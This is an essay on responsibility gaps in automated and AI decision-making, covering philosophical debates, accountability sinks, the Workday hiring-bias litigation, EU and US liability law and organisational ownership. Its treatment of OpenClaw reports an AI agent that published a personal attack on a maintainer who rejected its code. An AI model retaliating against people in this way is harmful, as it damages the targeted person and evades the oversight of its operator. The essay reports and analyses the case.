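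Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs takes this view of autonomous robots. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. This seems to be mostly a dispute about words, since Königs could speak of blameless harms instead and a city would still have to decide how many of them to accept.

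In 2016, Simpson and Müller proposed a way to decide when to accept failures for which nobody is culpable, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is culpable, and society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI systems on similar terms, provided that they reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person and fail as rarely as technologically feasible. A model that halved the number of wrong refusals across the city but doubled them among shift workers would probably not meet the condition about risk to each person.

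Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is still unclear what reasonable care requires with AI, so the comparison with bridges assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They also worry that the phrase "technologically feasible" could leave engineers to set the standard alone. An engineer can measure how often the model wrongly refuses people, but she has no special authority to decide how many wrong refusals a city should tolerate.

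John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome and that autonomous machines let us embrace them. A tragic choice is one in which every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a city has one emergency flat and two families with equally strong claims to it. A caseworker who has to choose may feel guilty for years, although either choice would have wronged a family. If a machine chose, nobody would have to feel that guilt.

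This argument covers few of the decisions that offices automate. Joan's refusal wasn't a tragic choice, because the office should have paid her. An office may also call a choice tragic when it could have avoided the choice, perhaps by renting a second flat. Danaher writes more about moral responsibility than legal liability, as a reviewer points out on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship. So a city could accept his argument about guilt and still compensate the family that lost out.

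### Four barriers that are older than learning systems

In 1996, eight years before Matthias, most software followed written rules, but the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum already worried about missing responsibility and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning and explains what each one obscures. It starts from the idea that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty.

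| Barrier | How it works | What it obscures |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody can say whose action produced the harm | Who caused it |
| Bugs | Developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of software | Whether anyone was at fault |
| Blaming the computer | People speak as if the machine had made a moral choice | Who can answer for it |
| Ownership without liability | A company keeps the rights to its software and disclaims the harm | Nothing, but it lets a blameworthy company avoid answering |

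Vendors could use Matthias's argument as a version of the "bugs" barrier, excusing nearly any failure by repeating his claim that a system which learns by trial and error must make mistakes. But even when a mistake is unavoidable, it may be possible to prevent its consequences. For example, a lift company that can't prevent every long wait can still put a telephone on the 34th floor for people who are stuck there.

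Cooper and colleagues also separate accountability from blame. A society can make someone accountable because she can explain what happened or because of her position, even if she didn't directly cause the harm. The head of Joan's office might therefore have to answer for the refusal without being at fault. This considerably weakens Matthias's conclusion, because someone can still be required to explain a harm when nobody is to blame for it.

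### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. They also point out that gaps can arise with systems that don't learn.

A *culpability gap* occurs when nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, an insurer's model might refuse a treatment after combining two small data errors, one from a hospital and one from a pharmacy, that even a careful person would have missed.

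A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain their decisions to one another. Suppose a doctor at an insurer ends a patient's cover because a model rated the patient as recovered. When the patient's daughter asks why, the doctor can't give her a medical reason.

A *public accountability gap* exists when a public body can't explain itself to a public forum. For example, a council committee might ask why refusals of housing benefit have doubled and be told that the vendor considers the model a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors that couldn't or wouldn't explain errors in American welfare systems. They also describe how digital systems move discretion from caseworkers, who meet the public, to programmers and data analysts, who usually don't.

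The fourth is the *active responsibility gap*, which concerns people's duties before anything goes wrong. A vendor's engineers may think that their job is to make the model accurate and that the benefit office will look after people in hardship. If the office assumes that the vendor has already checked how the model treats these people, neither of them will check.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Strict liability would make the vendor pay regardless of fault, but Joan might still not get a reason. Explaining the model's calculation wouldn't make anyone check the next version.

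### Gaps that serve the institution

A responsibility gap can also exist because managers prefer one. In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies calls a structure that absorbs blame an *accountability sink*. Nguyen and colleagues give dense bureaucracies and opaque algorithms as examples.

A sink separates the person who hears a complaint from anyone who could change the decision. For example, when an airline oversells a flight and bumps a passenger, she can shout at the gate clerk, but the clerk is only applying a policy. The executive who wrote the policy never meets her, so he doesn't have to defend it or learn what it does to people. A model can make an especially effective sink because the clerk in Joan's office can truthfully say that nobody there decided her claim.

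The management scholars Vesa and Tienari, whom Nguyen and colleagues discuss, argue that organisations exploit such structures by presenting AI as objective and free of human influence. They call this *rationalized unaccountability*. A motive is easy to find, since managers are safer when they can't be questioned, and Robodebt lasted longer because the department avoided appeals that might have set a precedent.

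But having a motive doesn't prove that anyone planned the responsibility gap. A city may buy a model to save money, sign the vendor's standard contract and cut the staff who answered the phone, without anyone intending to make complaints useless. Managers' response to a cheap remedy is better evidence. Printing on each letter the name of someone who can reverse the decision costs very little, so if managers have the staff to do this and still refuse, they probably find the gap convenient.

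### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the usual talk of barriers to accountability is too optimistic, because it suggests that better standards or audits can always restore it. They call an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable *constitutive unaccountability*. They used 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and other AI professionals to identify the conditions that produce it, which they sorted into nine categories and 20 narrower themes. They then turned each theme into a diagnostic question, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

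They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding name and its own blog, and for more than a week no one could identify its operator. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

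Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The count is less alarming than it sounds, because three of the questions were whether the AI system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or experience consequences. The answers would be the same for a carefully supervised system that reads X-rays. The researchers also relied on three public sources, and they acknowledge that they may have found so many conditions partly because OpenClaw is unusually autonomous.

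Their own appendix gives the best reason not to read the paper as proof that accountability is impossible. It rates how hard each theme would be to overcome:

| Could any arrangement overcome it? | Number of themes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with existing measures | 3 | A named person lacks the authority to intervene |
| Partly with existing measures, partly with new arrangements | 3 | Companies shift blame by design or by contract |
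| Yes, but only with new arrangements | 10 | Nobody can trace an outcome through the supply chain |
| It depends on whether an applicable law exists | 1 | The law is unclear or missing |
| No | 3 | The AI system can't feel remorse |

All three of the impossible themes are about the AI system itself answering for its decisions. Joan needs a person who can explain the refusal and reverse it, rather than a model that feels remorse, and nothing about the model prevents the city from appointing such a person. Nguyen and colleagues accept this, since they say that no effort can succeed while the arrangement persists but that most arrangements could change. So the paper shows that the arrangement must change, and that trying harder within it may waste time.

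Their rating of opacity looks too hopeful. They class it among the problems that existing measures can solve, including methods for explaining a model's output, but those methods often leave out what drove a decision. Accountability doesn't always depend on solving opacity, however. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's false answer.

### A case in which nobody is at fault

In another version of Joan's case, the city avoids all its earlier mistakes. The manager compares the model with caseworkers and with a readable formula, and the model makes the fewest errors. Engineers test it on thousands of claims, including many from people who work irregular shifts. The office keeps two caseworkers to hear appeals within a week, and every refusal letter includes their phone number.

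Then Joan's employer switches to five-week payslips, which no employer in the city had used before, and the model refuses her claim. She phones, and a caseworker corrects the mistake four days later. But Joan had been about to move to a cheaper flat, and the landlord has let it to someone else.

Nobody in this story deserves blame, so Matthias's culpability gap exists. It isn't unique to neural networks. A written rule with a monthly income limit would also have excluded Joan, and a careful caseworker who had never seen a five-week payslip might have refused her too. The head of the office is still accountable, because she can explain to a tribunal what went wrong, why she chose the model and how she limited the damage. The tribunal might accept all of this and still think the city owes Joan something for the flat.

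Now change one fact at a time and leave the rest of the story as it was.

| Changed fact | Who becomes responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers skipped shift workers in their tests to meet a deadline | The engineers, and the manager if she knew | Careless testing |
| A clerk had reported several refusals like Joan's, and the manager ignored him | The manager | Leaving a known fault in place |
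| The vendor had replaced the model without telling the city | The vendor's managers | Making the city's tests worthless |
| The manager let the model keep learning from new claims and never retested it | The manager | Giving up control that she could have kept |
| The office had cut both caseworkers, and the appeal took six months | Whoever made the cut | The delay, though not the original refusal |

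In the version where the model keeps learning, its behaviour is less predictable, as Matthias says, but the manager is more responsible than before. She couldn't foresee every change, but she could have rerun the old tests each month. Nobody needs to know how the network combined the facts of Joan's claim to make any of these judgements.

The version with the clerk is the hardest to judge because it depends on how many reports the manager needs before she should act. One odd refusal among 500 claims is weak evidence of a fault, but a third from the same employer is hard to ignore. Opacity does matter here. If the office used a written rule, one report might be enough, since the clerk could read the rule and see that it assumes a four-week month. With a neural network, one report shows only that one claim went wrong, and someone has to run altered claims to find out why.

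Opacity can therefore lengthen the time that everyone is reasonably unaware of a fault. The manager can shorten it by having those tests run as soon as complaints arrive. If she never does, she may remain unaware for years, but her ignorance is no longer an excuse after the first few complaints.

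## Whom does the law hold liable?

A tribunal may think the city owes Joan something for the flat she lost, but it can award money only if a law allows it. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general statute on liability for harm from AI. Injured people must use older kinds of claim, which courts developed for human decisions and for machines that an expert could take apart.

### Five kinds of claim

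*Contract* is often the simplest route for someone who has one. She must show that the other side made a promise, broke it and caused her a loss. The system's opacity hardly matters if the company promised a result, such as a refund within 30 days, but it matters more if the company promised to decide in a certain way, as in the Lokken case, because the company holds the evidence. Joan has no contract with the vendor, and her right to help with rent comes from a statute.

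To succeed in a claim of *negligence*, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. They make exceptions for some false statements, which is how Moffatt won against Air Canada.

Opacity makes it particularly hard to prove the cause. Suppose an office skipped a test that a careful office would have run, and so wrongly refused 3,000 people instead of 2,000. Its carelessness harmed 1,000 people, but each of the 3,000 has only a one in three chance of being among them. Civil courts usually require a probability of more than half, so all 3,000 could lose. Rerunning each claim on a properly tested version of the model would identify the 1,000, but the claimants would need both versions and a court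 willing to order the vendor to run them.

*Product liability* lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is defective, since good models make mistakes too. She may have to compare the model with a safer design, which requires test data that the vendor holds. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

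In *discrimination law*, a claimant can often win without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. American lawyers call this a *disparate impact* claim. She identifies a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group, and the employer then has to justify it as necessary for the job. She needn't explain how the model works if she can compare its results for thousands of people, but she rarely has the data to do so. Employers can also defeat a claim without the court deciding whether they used AI, as they could in two recent decisions described in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026).

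*Judicial review* lets a claimant ask a court to find a public body's decision unlawful, for example because the body misread the statute or ignored something relevant. If she wins, the court normally cancels the decision and orders a new one, but it seldom awards damages. An opaque model can hide an unlawful reason, though judges can also hold the opacity against the public body. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for bias. The vendor kept the details of the training data secret, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the police from their duty to check.

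### Can a software vendor be the employer's legal agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He alleges that its screening tools use machine learning and put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The public rulings don't establish whether the tools are neural networks.

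American employment discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that a software vendor isn't an employer. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' legal agent when they let it reject applicants for them. The legal agent here is the company, although lawyers sometimes write as if it were the algorithm.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know, and if the law didn't cover vendors either, nobody would be liable. Lin concluded that Congress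 had closed this gap by extending the law to agents, whether they reject people with software or with staff who read CVs.

As in the Lokken case, this early ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true. Lin also dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

Workday says in its defence that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Mobley's lawyers point to Workday's website, which offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and to a rejection he received less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. The timing suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show whose criteria the software applied. The employer could have set a simple rule, such as requiring a licence.

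A legal agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, and an employer can't easily control a model it can't interpret. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the legal test is whether the employer has a right of control, even if it rarely uses it. An employer can override Workday's recommendations, turn off features or cancel the contract. On its own, this argument would make most suppliers their customers' agents, because customers can usually cancel those contracts too.

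Chang therefore adds a test of how much weight the vendor's output has in the decision. A company whose tool rejects people before anyone reads their applications is an agent, but a company that sells a spreadsheet is not, even if an employer uses it to filter out older applicants. If the tool only recommends, the answer depends on what recruiters do with the recommendations. If it scores 1,000 applicants and recruiters never open the files of the bottom 900, the tool has in practice rejected those 900 people, even though the recruiters were free to choose any of them.

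California's employment regulations have used a similar definition since October 2025. Under them, an agent is anyone who exercises a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated system. Chang calls Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers independent drafters, and he sees their agreement as strong evidence for the theory. They don't look very independent, though, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's order and the lawyers wrote their latest complaint for her court.

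In January 2026, lawyers suing Eightfold, another recruitment software company, relied instead on consumer reporting laws, which give people the right to see and dispute reports about themselves. If those laws cover applicants' scores, a rejected applicant could find out what a vendor had told an employer without first proving discrimination.

### The ruling of June 2026 and what remains open

On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California's own discrimination law go ahead. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected this because an agent is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring. Under Workday's argument, someone like Mobley would have to prove a case against each of 100 employers before he could hold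 their shared vendor liable.

Lin also held that California law could apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff can argue that the tools treat signs of medical leave as a stand-in for disability. Lin rejected two other additions to the case, a race claim by an Asian American applicant and a theory about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add them.

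Evidence has been harder to get. A month earlier, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler had ruled that Workday could keep the data from its bias tests confidential under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them. But some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out.

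Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously and refuse to show the results in court. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a firm that defends employers, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. That is sensible advice for a client, but it could leave a court with less information about a model than the vendor has, even when the mathematics doesn't prevent disclosure. Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

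In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone in the same position (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Their experts say that Black applicants' rejection rate was more than 18 standard deviations from the expected rate, and women's more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. A standard deviation here measures how far results typically vary by chance, so 18 of them practically rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the gap is large. If employers reject about 80 percent of applicants, 18 standard deviations is a gap of about 10 percentage points when each group contains 10,000 people, and about one point when each contains a million. It also doesn't rule out differences in qualifications or in the jobs people applied for as explanations.

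Workday replied on 10 November that the applicants can't show its tools were used against them in the same way, according to *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026). This may be the company's best argument against a group claim, since customers can choose which features to use.

The age claim is further along but legally weaker. Lin provisionally allowed it to proceed as a nationwide group claim in May 2025, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, HR Dive reports. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case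 ends.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools unlawfully disadvantaged anyone, or whether the company in fact acted as the employers' agent. The appeals court above Lin hasn't ruled on the agency theory in this case. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Employers would remain liable for their own hiring even if a court ruled against Workday.

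### What American statutes add

Some states have stopped waiting for the courts and now regulate particular decisions.

| Law | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers must get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | A licensed clinician must make any denial of care on medical grounds | January 2025 |
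| Texas, Senate Bill 815 | Health insurers' reviewers may not use an automated system to make denials | September 2025 |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must give notice of its use | January 2026 |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | A medical director must personally review denials on medical grounds | July 2026 |

The insurance laws mostly specify who must make the decision. Regulators can enforce them, but patients don't automatically get compensation when an insurer breaks them. Requiring a physician's decision also helps little if physicians sign denials in batches, as Cigna's allegedly did. Such state laws generally can't help people in Lokken's position, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules do require those plans to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. Under official guidance from 2024,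 a predicted length of stay is not enough by itself to end someone's coverage.

California banned firing decisions made by AI alone in September 2026, less than a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work. How much the ban protects workers will depend on what a manager has to do before a dismissal counts as her decision. If she can approve a list of names without looking at anyone's work, employers could comply with almost no effort.

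In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious state law. It would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and similar matters. Businesses objected to the cost. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance of human review. These would help Joan get her refusal corrected, but they put much less pressure on a vendor to find the fault before she applied.

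### When may a machine decide in Europe?

The EU has regulated automated decisions since 2018 through its data protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed. The article applies whether the software follows written rules or uses a neural network.

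A deployer might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve each output, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses statistical methods to score how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

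The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank couldn't explain the score, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to. Lin closed a similar gap in American law by treating the vendor as an agent. Both rulings depend on how much the recipient relies on the output, but neither sets a numerical threshold. If Daniel Osei spends five seconds on each of the model's refusals and approves 99 of every 100, a court could well find that the model makes the decisions.

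In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can ask to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data was used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

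Auditors produced this kind of explanation when they changed Joan's five-week payslip to four weeks. The company can produce one without tracing the calculation through the network, so opacity is not much of an excuse. Trade secrecy isn't a complete excuse either, because a company that claims it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The GDPR also allows claims for compensation, including for distress. The claimant must prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between the two. A wrong decision isn't necessarily an infringement, so someone can receive a good explanation of a mistake and still have no claim to compensation under the GDPR.

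Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there can generally let software make significant decisions alone if they tell people, let them respond and offer human review. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. The change leaves more of the work to the affected person, who has to notice the mistake and ask for a review. Joan could do that, but many of Michigan's claimants never saw the questionnaire that led to a finding of fraud.

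### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on vendors and deployers before anyone has suffered harm. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits.

Article 14 requires vendors to design such a system so that people can oversee it properly. These overseers must be able to interpret an output, reject it or stop the system, and they should stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. In experiments, reviewers often miss errors, so a deployer could probably meet these requirements and still send out many wrong decisions. But the logs would help a tribunal find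 out what had happened.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affected her. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so the right would still apply if a caseworker signed off on it.

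The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so claimants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either.

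Companies that break the AI Act can be fined, but the Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have let claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and courts would sometimes have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harmful output. That would have helped in cases like the one where 3,000 people can't show which of them were harmed by carelessness. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each country's law.

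### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court can consider that a system keeps learning after its sale. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects it introduces through updates while the product is under its control. These rules remove the excuse, which Matthias's lift company might have used, that the machine had changed since it left the factory.

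Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, according to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides. But the law helps them in two ways. First, if a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Second, the court presumes that the product is defective if the defendant refuses to disclose that evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act could therefore still help a claimant.

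The second kind of help deals with opacity. If the claimant has received the evidence but would still find it excessively difficult to prove her case because the technology is so complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. She doesn't have to explain how the network works, but she needs evidence beyond the bad outcome itself, such as a series of similar failures or an expert's comparison with other devices.

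A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is the part of the directive closest to Matthias's argument. It should be hard to use for a fault that testing the model on more varied cases could have revealed, and national governments can exclude it in some circumstances.

The limits on which types of damage count matter most for critical workflows. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as covering damage to natural persons, which leaves out companies. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and the loss of private data. They can also claim for income lost as a result of any of these, but not for financial loss alone or for discrimination. Most people wrongly refused a benefit,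 a loan or a job by a model therefore have no claim under the directive.

National parliaments must write the directive into law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't always interpret a statute from the 1980s to cover an online model.

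### Who bears the cost in the end?

A judgment determines whom the injured person can collect from, and contracts between the companies then determine which one ends up paying. A vendor's standard terms often disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and cap the vendor's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. Some contracts also contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

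Suppose a model's mistakes cost a city €2 million in compensation and legal fees, and the contract limits the vendor's share to €150,000. The city pays the other €1.85 million. If the vendor could have prevented the whole loss with a €300,000 test, the test would have saved the two of them €1.7 million overall, but the vendor would have spent €300,000 to save €150,000. The city had good reason to pay for the test, provided it knew about the risk and the vendor would allow the test.

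Chang defends this system because companies can negotiate over who bears the risk. Workday has more than 10,000 business customers, and he sees its indemnity clauses as the proper way to divide the cost after a court has held the company liable. Large employers can probably bargain with a vendor, but a small clinic or town will usually have to accept the standard terms, and the people the model judges don't take part in the negotiation. The contract doesn't bind those people, however, and under the new EU directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

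Insurance may not cover the loss either. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced into general liability policies optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for other business policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Whether a deployer is covered can therefore depend on how its policy defines AI. An exclusion limited to generative AI might apply to a language model that reads benefit claims but not to an older scoring formula that decides the same claims.

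A deployer remains just as liable when its insurance policy excludes the claim. If the deployer has enough money, it pays the claim itself and so has a stronger reason to check the model. If it doesn't, the injured person may win in court and collect very little.

### One refusal and one injury

Suppose Joan lives in an EU country and the model refuses her claim in 2028. She loses €2,000 in benefits and has to spend another €3,000 on moving and a more expensive flat. In the same year Marek, a hospital patient, receives too much medicine from a new infusion pump whose neural network sets the dose. The overdose damages his kidneys, and he loses €5,000 in wages while he recovers.

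Joan can ask the office for an explanation under the GDPR if the model decided alone, and under the AI Act even if a caseworker took part. Once she knows about the payslip, she can appeal and should recover the €2,000. The other €3,000 is harder to recover. She can't use the Product Liability Directive, however badly the vendor built the model, because her loss is purely financial.

That leaves a claim against the city. If national law allowed the office to automate its decisions and she received a prompt human review, she may not be able to prove an infringement of the GDPR. If the office ignored her request for a review for six months, she can argue that a timely review would have saved the flat. She could also sue under national rules on the liability of public bodies, but these differ between countries and may require her to prove fault. The vendor will probably pay her nothing, although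 the city may recover some of its money from the vendor under their contract.

Marek can claim compensation from the pump's manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. He can show his injury and the dose in his medical records, which should be enough to make the claim plausible and get the pump's logs. If the manufacturer withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If the logs are too complex to settle the matter, he can rely on evidence that the overdose probably came from the pump. He can also recover his €5,000 in lost wages because they resulted from a physical injury.

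The manufacturer would still owe Marek the full amount if a nurse had also missed a warning light, though it might recover part of the money from the hospital. If the hospital had substantially changed the software, it could be liable as a manufacturer. Marek has no right to an explanation under Article 86, which doesn't cover medical devices, but he is much more likely than Joan to be compensated in full.

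## Which arrangements make someone answerable?

Joan and Marek can go to court only after the harm, and a judge then has to work out who was responsible. An organisation could settle this before it switches a system on, but many apparently haven't. Researchers at the Wharton business school asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer when an AI system makes a consequential mistake. About a quarter named the employee using it, and similar shares named that employee's manager and the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* Around 10 percent named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

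The question comes from Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), published on 13 October. Respondents may have imagined different mistakes, and an employee who types a careless instruction is in a different position from a manager who gives an AI agent too many permissions. Companies may also have settled the matter clearly but in different ways, so the split doesn't prove that anybody is confused. But when Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, asks senior leaders who is accountable, they most often answer that they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that relays his remarks to Bloomberg.

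Two surveys by Pearl Meyer, a leadership consultancy, support him. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 90 percent of directors thought the most senior executives and their direct reports were responsible for leading AI. Among the executives, 32 percent named top executives as a group, 27 percent named individual business leaders, 22 percent named the level below the top, and 17 percent named the heads of functions such as finance. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in the second survey, 34 percent of top executives said it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI, compared with 53 percent of directors.

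The surveys had 108 and 116 respondents. If 40 of the 116 were top executives, the margin of error on that 34 percent would be about 15 points either way. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer also offers an innocent explanation, that many departments use AI, so many people have a part in it. Sharing responsibility this way is reasonable for strategy, but a claimant who was wrongly refused needs one person who is answerable for the decision.

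Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 technology executives at large American organisations. Three in four expected their company to hold IT leadership responsible if an AI agent harmed a customer or exposed data, yet six in ten said IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato, which paid for the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents and so gains from this worry. But IBM found something similar among 2,000 technology executives, according to *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026).

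### A named owner who can stop the system

The simplest remedy is to name one person who is answerable for each system before it starts running. That person's name goes on the refusal letter, so the clerk, the IT department and the vendor can't keep passing a complaint to each other. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. The article adds that the named person needs the authority to change or suspend the system.

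She also needs to be able to use that authority quickly. Entrepreneur reports that an automated email system at a large American retailer sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells monitoring software, and doesn't name the retailer. If it is accurate, the system sent an average of more than 3,000 messages an hour, so an owner who spent an hour getting permission to stop it would let about that many more go out.

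Catalyst, a workplace research organisation, argues from a survey of 2,891 European leaders that naming an owner matters less than how a company assigns decision rights and judges performance. The evidence is indirect because it concerns how companies manage inclusion, but the point is a good one, since an owner whose bonus depends on cutting caseworkers' jobs will be slow to switch off the model that replaced them.

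### Personal responsibility in British finance

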